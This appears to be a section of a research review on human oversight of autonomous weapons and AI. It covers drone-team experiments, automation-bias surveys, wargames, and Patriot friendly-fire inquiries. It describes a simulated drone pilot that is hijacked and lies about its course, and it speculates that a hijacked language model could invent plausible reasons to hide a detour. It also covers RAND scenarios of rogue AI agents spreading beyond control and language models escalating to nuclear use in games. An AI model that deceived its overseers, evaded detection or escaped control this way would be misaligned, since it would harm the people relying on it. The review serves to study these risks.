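The third experiment studied failure. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues, reports 22 teams of two students each, though the 2019 summary gives 20. The pilot was a trained experimenter in another room who imitated the earlier computer's restricted vocabulary. This setup, called the Wizard of Oz method, lets researchers decide exactly when and how the "machine" goes wrong. Each team flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions, one or two weeks apart. Every mission after the first included one display failure and one pilot failure, each with a time limit for recovery. The hijack happened once,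 near the end of the last mission.

| Failure | What happened | How the crew could recover | Teams that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation failure | The pilot's or photographer's display lost information, such as speed and altitude | Get the information from a teammate whose screen still worked | 65% |
| Autonomy failure | The pilot misunderstood a message, or flew on before the photographer had taken the picture | Repeat the correct information, or order the pilot back | 64% |
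| Malicious takeover | The pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied it | Notice the wrong course and report it | 41% |

The first two percentages are averages over many failures. The third is the share of teams that caught the hijack, nine of 22. With so few teams, the true rate could plausibly be between 23% and 61%.

Even so, nine is a poor result. During training, the experimenters had shown the navigators the dangerous waypoint and told them to raise the alarm if the drone headed there, so the crews knew in advance what the attack would look like. But the hijack came after more than three hours of flying that day, in a mission that already contained two other failures and, by the 2019 account, more targets than usual. The 41% therefore reflects tiredness and a heavy workload as well as the difficulty of catching a machine that gives false information. Moving the hijack to an early,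 quiet mission would separate these effects, although a real attacker would probably also choose a busy moment.

The crews that detected the hijack had to trust the drone's actual course over the pilot's account of it. An attacker who also falsified the displays would presumably have fooled more crews.

Although the figures for the other two failures were nearly equal, teams overcame more of the display failures and fewer of the pilot failures as the missions went on. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues also timed how long teams took to work out a response and carry it out, and found them more resilient when a display failed than when the pilot did. They suggest this is because a display failure is easy to see, strange behaviour takes longer to recognise as a fault, and people may have trusted the pilot too much and themselves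 too little.

Too much trust does not easily explain the trend. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.1 after the first session to 3.5 after the second, on a five-point scale, while teams were getting worse at handling its failures, though trust may still have been too high. The order of the failures may explain part of the decline in the teams' performance. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) gives a schedule in which the simplest pilot failure occurs only in the second and sixth missions, and the most complex one in the fourth, eighth and tenth.

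### What the better teams did

The researchers sorted the teams into high, middle and low performers by their mission score, their efficiency at processing targets and the number of failures they overcame. Lematta reports that the three groups overcame an average of 1.8, 1.4 and 1.1 failures per mission, respectively. The middle group processed targets about as well as the top group and was not significantly worse at overcoming failures, but its mission scores were close to those of the bottom group. Coping with each failure seems to have hurt these teams' performance on the mission as a whole.

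The groups differed most clearly in *pushing*, which means sending teammates information they have not asked for. The best teams pushed about 1.2 messages a minute when everything worked, 1.6 when a display failed and 2.0 when the pilot failed. The weakest teams pushed 0.9, 1.4 and 1.5, so their rate barely differed between the two kinds of failure. The best teams also asked teammates for more information, which is called *pulling*, during pilot failures. The groups did not differ in the total number of messages they sent.

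This finding partly reflects the design of the task, because nearly every failure in the simulator could be fixed by passing on information. Talking would not help a crew fix a jammed gun. But much of the handover problem in a drone raid does involve passing on information, for example when a second operator can see that ten drones have turned and the first cannot.

To test whether the best teams also experimented more, Lematta counted messages with new content or a new combination of sender and recipient separately from routine ones. The top group sent an average of 46 new messages per mission, the middle group 22 and the bottom group 36. Only the difference between the top and middle groups was statistically significant, at a looser threshold than usual. The weakest teams also sent many new messages, so trying new things isn't enough to make a team perform well.

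Demir, McNeese and Cooke prefer an explanation based on rhythm. They recorded, minute by minute, which members had sent a message, and calculated the *determinism* of the pattern, which is the share of recurring moments that belong to longer repeated sequences. A team that wrote in the same order for the whole mission would score 100%, and one whose pattern never repeated would score 0%. In the second experiment, teams with the computer pilot tended to be rigid, teams with a novice were erratic, and teams with the scripted pilot fell in between and did best. They conclude that a team needs some stability but not too much.

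The evidence from the failure experiment is weaker. Of its two example teams, the article calls the more rigid one better, although that team scored 48% and the other scored 54%. An intermediate rhythm could also be a result of a team's competence rather than its cause.

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, by Johnson, Demir and colleagues, reports another experiment, which gives better evidence of cause because the researchers assigned the training themselves. They divided 30 teams into three groups before the teams flew with a person posing as a synthetic pilot. One group practised with a pilot that exchanged information at the right moments, one learned about the pilot's shortcomings, and a control group did neither. The teams trained in coordination sent more information unprompted relative to what they requested, photographed targets faster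 and overcame more of the pilot's failures. An army could adopt this training fairly cheaply because it requires no changes to the machine.

### Calibrating trust

The training about the pilot's shortcomings was meant to produce *calibrated trust*, which *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) defines as a match between how much people trust a machine and what it can do. Without that match, people underuse a capable machine or follow a weak one into mistakes. Researchers measure trust through questionnaires, bodily signals such as brain activity, or behaviour, such as whether people take the machine's advice. These measures can give different results. For example, a person may report little trust in a turret but still approve everything it proposes because they have no time to do otherwise.

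In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, teams that had learned about the pilot's weaknesses reported steadier trust in it over time, but they performed no better than the control group. This counts against the idea that warning people about a machine's limits is enough. A navigator can know that the pilot sometimes misunderstands messages without knowing what to type when it happens. It may also matter that the researchers measured trust in general, while a crew needs to know whether to trust this machine now.

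Explanations can supply that more specific knowledge. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, cite an experiment by Chien and colleagues in which software proposed new routes for a drone. When participants could see the reason for a route change, they accepted the software's proposals twice as often. An earlier correlation between participants' trust in the software and how often they complied also disappeared. They may have begun to judge the reason given instead of relying on their general opinion of the software.

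But doubling compliance helps only if the proposals are good. If the software had a wrong map, a clear explanation based on that map might have persuaded people just as well. Lematta does cite a study by Mercado and colleagues (2016) in which people managing several drones not only trusted the software more but also performed better when it showed more of its reasoning. For a turret, a useful explanation would probably include evidence the operator can check, such as the camera image beside the radar track, as well as the statement that the object is hostile.

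### Automation bias in nine countries

The drone experiments involved a few dozen students at a time, nearly all at one American university. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,016 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Michael Horowitz is the former official who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive.

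Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, and features were clouded or hidden. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong and came from a human analyst or an AI, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. These combinations made eight treatments, and a control condition without advice brought the total to nine conditions.

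The main measure was *switching*, the share of rounds in which people changed their answer after receiving advice, which averaged 23%. This understates the influence of the advice, because people had little reason to switch when it agreed with them. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice contradicted people in about half the rounds, so they switched in up to 46% of disagreements.

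Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with experience. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index from 0 to 1. The estimated chance of people changing their answer on an AI's advice was 20% for those with no background in AI, peaked at 25% and dropped to 16% at the top of the scale. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

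The rise is better supported than the fall. The 16% estimate is for a score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.86, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31. For a score of 0.86, the study's coefficients give an estimate of between 19% and 20%, about the same as for a complete beginner. The study also did not assign people their background in AI, so whatever led some of them to learn about it may also have affected how they took advice.

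Other factors had effects of similar size. People were 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answer on an AI's advice when the pictures were harder, and 1.7 points more likely when the AI was described as extensively tested. Each extra correct answer during practice made them about 1 point less likely to switch. People followed a well-tested human more readily than a well-tested AI, but when the adviser was still being tested, they followed the AI more readily.

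It is less clear whether all this amounts to automation bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, which is barely better than chance. For somebody that unsure, taking advice is reasonable and risks little accuracy. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for low-ranking personnel because the task needs no special expertise, but a trained aircraft spotter would have much more accuracy to lose by deferring to the advice.

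If the rising part of the curve holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make operators more inclined to defer to it than no course would. Wood proposes that operators spend time trying to trick their own system, which would give them a different kind of experience. An army could compare the two by assigning some crews to each and then feeding both groups wrong advice.

### How many machines one person can supervise

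*Fan-out* is a common estimate of how many vehicles one person can supervise. It equals the time a vehicle can safely go without attention divided by the time the operator needs to attend to it, plus one. If a drone can fly by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.

This leaves the operator no spare time. If one of the five drones develops a fault that takes 60 seconds to sort out instead of 15, each of the other four waits 45 seconds longer than is safe. In Woods's resilience theory, the operator was already saturated before the fault occurred.

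In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested how many missiles one operator could supervise. They had 42 members of the US Navy redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, performance dropped significantly, and so did *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. They suggest that performance starts to suffer once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

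In the raid of forty drones, the operator approves twelve shots in 100 seconds at 8 seconds each, and so is busy 96% of the time. Staying below 70% would allow only eight approvals. The comparison is loose, because redirecting missiles is a different job from approving shots, but it suggests that the earlier time budget made generous assumptions about the operator as well as the guns. The limit also depends heavily on how much work each machine requires of its operator, so saying that one person can control a certain number of drones means little unless the task is specified.

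### Taking back control after a quiet period

People also miss signals when they have too little to do. During the Second World War the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. In the results he published in 1948, they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

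Cummings and colleagues ran a modern version in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). For four hours, participants supervised a group of simulated vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. Even among the five best performers, four were distracted more than a third of the time. At least one of these four did well by looking back at the screen regularly.

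This is encouraging for work in which problems develop over many minutes, but less so for a turret crew, because an operator who looks up every few minutes could miss an entire 100-second raid. An alarm would help, but the operator would then have to work out what is happening.

Experiments with cars give some idea of how long that takes. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The handover example allowed the turret's operator 12 seconds to understand a new situation, which may be realistic for a typical person but too short for a slow one. If a designer plans around the average, the drones will arrive before the slowest operators understand the situation. The drivers in the study faced no emergency and could take their time, and an emergency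 could make people faster or more careless.

### From the 2022 review to current AI

In its 2022 review, the National Academies committee expected human-AI teams to outperform people or AI alone only if the people could understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time. The committee found that nobody had measured how much the various features of a team matter. It also wanted models of teamwork to take more account of the demands of military command.

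Horowitz and Kahn have since filled part of the first gap by comparing task difficulty, testing, confidence and experience on one scale, though only for individuals doing a simple task. The drone experiments with whole teams show that one kind of training worked better than another in one simulator, but they don't show how much training would make up for a worse display or a smaller crew.

Some research has also moved closer to military conditions. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues studied crews who worked with armed uncrewed vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. The crews fired live ammunition, and the researchers assessed trust within the crew as well as gunnery scores. Konaev and colleagues called for this kind of experiment under operational conditions. However, targets on a gunnery range do not try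 to deceive the crew.

Language models have changed the machine's side of the team most. In the drone experiments, participants needed a sheet of phrases that the pilot could understand, and the pilot sometimes failed because it misread a simple message. Current models understand ordinary English, so those results are dated. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested such a model with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Individuals working with AI produced solutions about as good as those of two-person teams without it. This is strong evidence that a language model can do some of a teammate's work, but the experiment did not test how people cope with a hijacked model.

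A fluent machine may make a hijack harder to catch. In the drone experiment, the pilot used a stilted vocabulary and only denied that it was heading for enemy territory, yet 13 of the 22 teams failed to stop it. A language model under an attacker's control could give a false reason for the detour, such as a storm or a change of orders, and the route-planning experiment suggests that people comply more when given a reason. Repeating the hijack with a real language model as the pilot would be a fairly simple way to test this.

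### What a simulator leaves out

The differences between groups in these experiments are more likely to hold for real crews than the percentages are. If coordination training helps students recover from a confused pilot, it may well help soldiers too, because it works by getting people to send information before anyone asks, and that doesn't depend on being a student. But the 41% of teams that caught the hijack doesn't predict how often gun crews would catch one, because they would have different training, different displays and much less time.

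Fear is the most obvious omission from these experiments. The students earned 10 dollars an hour and lost points for a failure. Fear might make a crew check the machine more carefully or accept whatever it proposes, and neither students at a keyboard nor adults answering a survey can show which. The experiments partly capture fatigue, since seven hours in a simulator are tiring, but fatigue built up along with practice, so their effects cannot easily be separated. The experiments also provide little evidence about how a crew would cope in its third week of night raids.

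The failures in the drone simulator followed a fixed schedule, whatever the teams did. A real enemy would study the crew. After watching a few raids, it might learn that the operator checks the map only when an alarm sounds, and then keep every deviation just below the alarm's threshold. It could also cause harmless false alarms for a week so that the crew stops responding to alarms. Researchers could reproduce some of this in the laboratory by giving a second group of participants the records of earlier missions, letting them choose when and how the machine fails, and paying them for each failure the crew misses. Training that works against a fixed schedule might do much worse against such opponents, particularly if it has taught the crew a routine that the opponents can learn.

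## Wargames, tabletop exercises and scenario studies

A wargame has an opponent who reacts to the other side's moves, whereas failures in the drone simulator followed a schedule. In a tabletop exercise, a group talks through a crisis that the organisers have written, usually without an opposing team. Most of the games below concern commanders and governments, who decide what a gun crew may do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, see wargames as a way to study human judgement in events that researchers cannot observe, such as a nuclear war.

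### One destroyer, one port

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND, a Californian think tank, drew lessons from a wargame set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies all had many autonomous systems. An article published by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan recounts the main moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The Americans cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the AI system that advised Chinese commanders. This had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on it.
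2. American and Japanese warships exercised around the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
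6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

The allies left most decisions to people and exposed mostly machines to attack, while China left many decisions to AI but still had crews aboard its ships and submarines. RAND concluded that the allied arrangement makes escalation less likely, because people can intervene and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. This arrangement also left the allies reacting to whatever China did.

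The moves only partly support this conclusion. The side with people in charge chose to sink the submarine. China may also have thought it could attack the cargo ship and the aircraft at little risk because nobody was aboard, so taking crews out of danger can make a first attack more tempting. RAND lists the speed of autonomous systems as a cause of escalation, but most turning points in the Sasakawa account are misjudgements about what the other side meant or would tolerate.

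A single game also cannot separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the players or of China's role as the side that wanted to change things. To do that, organisers would have to swap the arrangements and play many times.

The players also switched systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. An opponent who can see a warship cannot see its software settings, so this signal could easily be missed. If the opponent notices it, the threat may be more credible because nobody has to decide to fire, but a software mistake could then start the fight.

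### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has since turned to AI that no state controls. Its "Day After AGI" exercises are named after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. In each two-hour exercise, ten to sixteen people discuss, without preparation, a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, starting in spring 2025, of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The participants played the principals of the US National Security Council, who are the senior officials advising the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

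In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

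| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

In the first turn, the players' choices depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

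The players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An example with invented figures shows when a government should stop there. Suppose the players rate the harm that would follow from each choice on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | China is responsible | A rogue AI is responsible |
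|---|---|---|
| **Mobilise against China** | 20 | 100 |
| **Cooperate with China** | 60 | 30 |
| **No-regret measures only** | 40 | 40 |

If both explanations are equally likely, the expected harm is 60 from mobilising, 45 from cooperating and 40 from the no-regret measures alone. Those measures alone remain the best choice while the probability that China is responsible is between one third and three quarters. Knowing the culprit would reduce the expected harm to 25. But investigators need time to identify the culprit, and a rogue agent could keep spreading while they work.

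All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but the players doubted that the government could do it. The government does not know which robots and vehicles are in use, and private companies, some of them foreign, make and run them. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines. The groups also wanted experts who could analyse an unknown AI quickly, backups for critical infrastructure, a back channel to China and a way to counterattack. Their ideas for the counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Many players thought that once the agents had spread this far, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

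The runs differed mostly in what the players discussed. Only two groups considered how the public would react, and neither could agree on what to ask of people. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that every other plan depended on. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between runs. They also pool the results of the runs, so a reader cannot tell whether the officials in the fourth run chose differently from the junior analysts who dominated the third.

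The format explains some of the findings. Note-takers listened for missing capabilities and plans, so they were almost certain to produce a list of them. The pessimism in the second turn also follows largely from the script, in which the agents have already spread everywhere.

Some of the same complaints arose in a different scenario and in other countries, which makes them more credible, though the method was the same. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND and its partners ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 participants in each. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards became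 available for anyone to download. Nobody had set a threshold for a national crisis beforehand, so the officials spent time debating whether they faced one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks.

### Language models as players

Other researchers have language models play crisis games, either against each other or in parallel with people. The results matter for human control because a leader who takes a model's advice may approve every step and still be following the model's tendencies.

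In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts played a wargame in 48 teams. An American carrier group meets a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and each team recommends rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires, causing casualties among the militia, and the team has to respond to China's reaction. Three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9.

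The models imitated different people poorly. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often.

The researchers told some expert teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and they varied how well its crew was trained. Neither the stated accuracy nor the crew's training significantly affected the experts' choices. This would be worrying if it held generally, because the rules for using a weapon should depend on how well it works. But with about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the study could easily have missed a difference of 25 percentage points.

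These models are now outdated, as are those in two other experiments from that time. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises one in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis, and every model escalated. In the other, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI-led American council seemed to be trying to minimise confrontation, which made the people playing China more willing to move aggressively against it.

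Newer models still often choose differently from people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of students who had the same briefings and choices in four crisis simulations. Across the 63 decisions in the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. Across the 45 decisions in the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each decision offered three to six options, so random picks would match the students' about 17% to 33% of the time.

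The fall is partly an effect of the design, because the wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement, had only one round. The study also doesn't show how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell whether the models are unlike people or people vary a lot.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, without human players, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

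GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. A commander who had tested the model only in slow crises would have misjudged it. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

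In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), by contrast, AI players avoided war in a border crisis between two nuclear powers, even after one side received new tactical weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, so League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into a game cause much of the escalation. Panda and Reddie suspect the training texts, because strategists have written far more about threats than about how to accept defeat.

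A game between people and a model also suggests that instructions affect how a model plays. In November 2025, fifteen military representatives of NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0, an old model even then, in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that the model combined export bans, staged video footage and deniable underwater operations, and that its moves divided the allies. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and the Russia experts who reviewed the game found it too rational. Its instructions included a penalty for escalation. A single game with an older model cannot settle the dispute, but it shows that calling language models "aggressive" or "cautious" is misleading without a description of the game.

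League and Dawson made only a few runs, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players had no set goals at first and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the type of move separately. They argue that more runs of the same game would not be enough, because repetition makes a result more precise without correcting its bias.

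### Scenario studies without players

Some studies analyze a crisis scenario without having anyone play it. Three RAND papers from 2025 concern rogue or hijacked AI, and each starts from a different assumption.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) assumes that AGI exists, that millions of mobile, dexterous robots are in use, and that many share a weakness that would let an attacker take them over. In its example, hijacked robots, drones and vehicles carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads to keep emergency services out. About a million people live or work in the area.

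The greatest danger is a weakness shared by many robots. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into any one robot. If a million robots all had different software, the attacker could expect to capture about 10,000. If they all had the same software and the same flaw, the attacker would have a 99% chance of capturing none and a 1% chance of capturing all million. The average is the same, but only the second case could be a national catastrophe. Vermeer and colleagues recommend specialised robots, minimum security standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They think existing security practices, properly applied, could deal with the risk in most other settings.

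*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) assumes less about technology. It assumes only a general-purpose AI that acts autonomously and that human oversight fails to constrain. It finds no agreed warning signs and no threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency. Containment may also fail if the AI gains control of many computers before anyone notices. The paper recommends shared definitions, mandatory reporting and regular drills. The case for these measures doesn't depend on the worst scenario, because they would be useful even for much smaller incidents.

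Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, makes the strongest assumption, that a rogue AI has already spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer considers three responses that one country might carry out quickly and alone: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none is reliable and each could itself do enormous damage. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise had also proposed electromagnetic pulse weapons. Although a discussion can produce such an idea in minutes, engineering analysis is needed to find out whether it would work.

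### Why a game cannot give the odds of its own scenario

Games are most useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* recommends them for "weakly structured" problems, which are poorly defined and have no obvious right answer. A single run can reveal a gap. If a player asks who has the authority to switch off every delivery robot in Los Angeles and nobody at the table knows, the organisers need to check whether a plan exists that the players have never heard of, especially if most of them are junior analysts. Games also reveal choices planners would not have predicted, such as the blockade by a single destroyer.

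It is harder to establish how often people would make such choices. If all four groups in an exercise ask for the same thing, the share of all similar groups that would do so could still be as low as about 40%. More runs narrow this range. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs, with 119 participants, of another scenario in the RAND series, about a virus designed with AI. But more runs do not make the participants typical, because RAND invited people who already worked on AI policy or had an interest in it. League and Dawson also note that players in any wargame tend to act where real leaders might wait.

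Wargame designers also decide in advance how well the machines perform. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), researchers changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game to include autonomous vehicles. Such a game can show how players use a vehicle that is assumed to hit its target 70% of the time, but not whether a real vehicle would be that accurate.

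The game can't show how likely an attack is, however many times it is run, because the organisers make the attack happen in every run. The chance that rogue agents attack within a year and the government mishandles it is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance of mishandling it if it happens. Suppose three groups out of four mishandle it, and real governments would do so equally often. The combined chance is then 7.5% if the chance of an attack is one in ten, and 0.075% if it is one in a thousand.

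Rich Girven, who works on RAND's game series, describes its goal as preparedness, not prediction. Participants may still come away thinking the scenario more likely than they did before. In 1978 the psychologist John Carroll reported that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American election thought a Carter win more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Officials who have spent two hours responding to a simulated robot insurgency have imagined it in far more detail. Organisers could measure this effect by asking players how likely they think the scenario is before and after the game. Those estimates need evidence from outside the game, such as how often real AI agents have broken into computer systems without permission and how far they got.

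## Accident investigations: people supervising automated weapons

Some of the best-documented accidents in air defence involve Patriot, a US Army missile system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, software classifies them, and a crew in a van supervises the launch of interceptor missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen.

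### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The supposed missile appeared to be coming straight at them. The crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which replies with a code, and got no answer. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

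*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado because they covered the many types on sale worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have reflected what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery had not loaded a second, unencrypted set of codes that all coalition aircraft used. The battery could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

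According to the British account, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two estimates may be measured from different moments. A crew could radio the neighbouring battery in a minute, but in 10 seconds it could do little more than accept or reject what was on the screen. The British inquiry concluded that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it when its flight path changed.

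US Central Command investigated the same accident and emphasised a different cause, although it shared evidence with the British inquiry and the two agree on the events. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, found that the crew had followed the rules and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). By contrast, five of the eight factors the British inquiry identified concern the Patriot system.

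### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery in central Iraq mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The command centre ordered two launches, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command's public summary did not explain how so many people had confused an aircraft with a much faster missile.

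Breaking Defense reported that by then the Army had brought in safety measures meant to put people firmly in control. Operators at three sites took part in the decision, but they were poor checks on each other because each treated the others' mistake as confirmation.

### Why a quiet sky is dangerous

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, in which most alarms are real and hesitation lets missiles through. In 30 days of war, however, Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

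An example with invented figures shows why the proportion matters. Suppose a radar tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft and 2 hostile missiles. The software wrongly raises an alarm for 1% of the friendly aircraft, which makes 10 false alarms. It detects 95% of the hostile missiles, which makes 1.9 true alarms on average. Only 1.9 of the 11.9 alarms, or 16%, are real. The same software does much better when there are more attackers:

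| Hostile missiles among 1,000 friendly aircraft | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.9 | 16% |
| 20 | 10 | 19 | 66% |
| 200 | 10 | 190 | 95% |

A crew that has practised only against raids of 200 missiles learns that alarms are nearly always real, which is true in those exercises. If it trusts alarms as much in a war with 2 missiles, most of its shots will hit its own side's aircraft. Winning control of the air can make this worse, because it leaves mostly friendly aircraft in the sky. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes this shift in Iraq.

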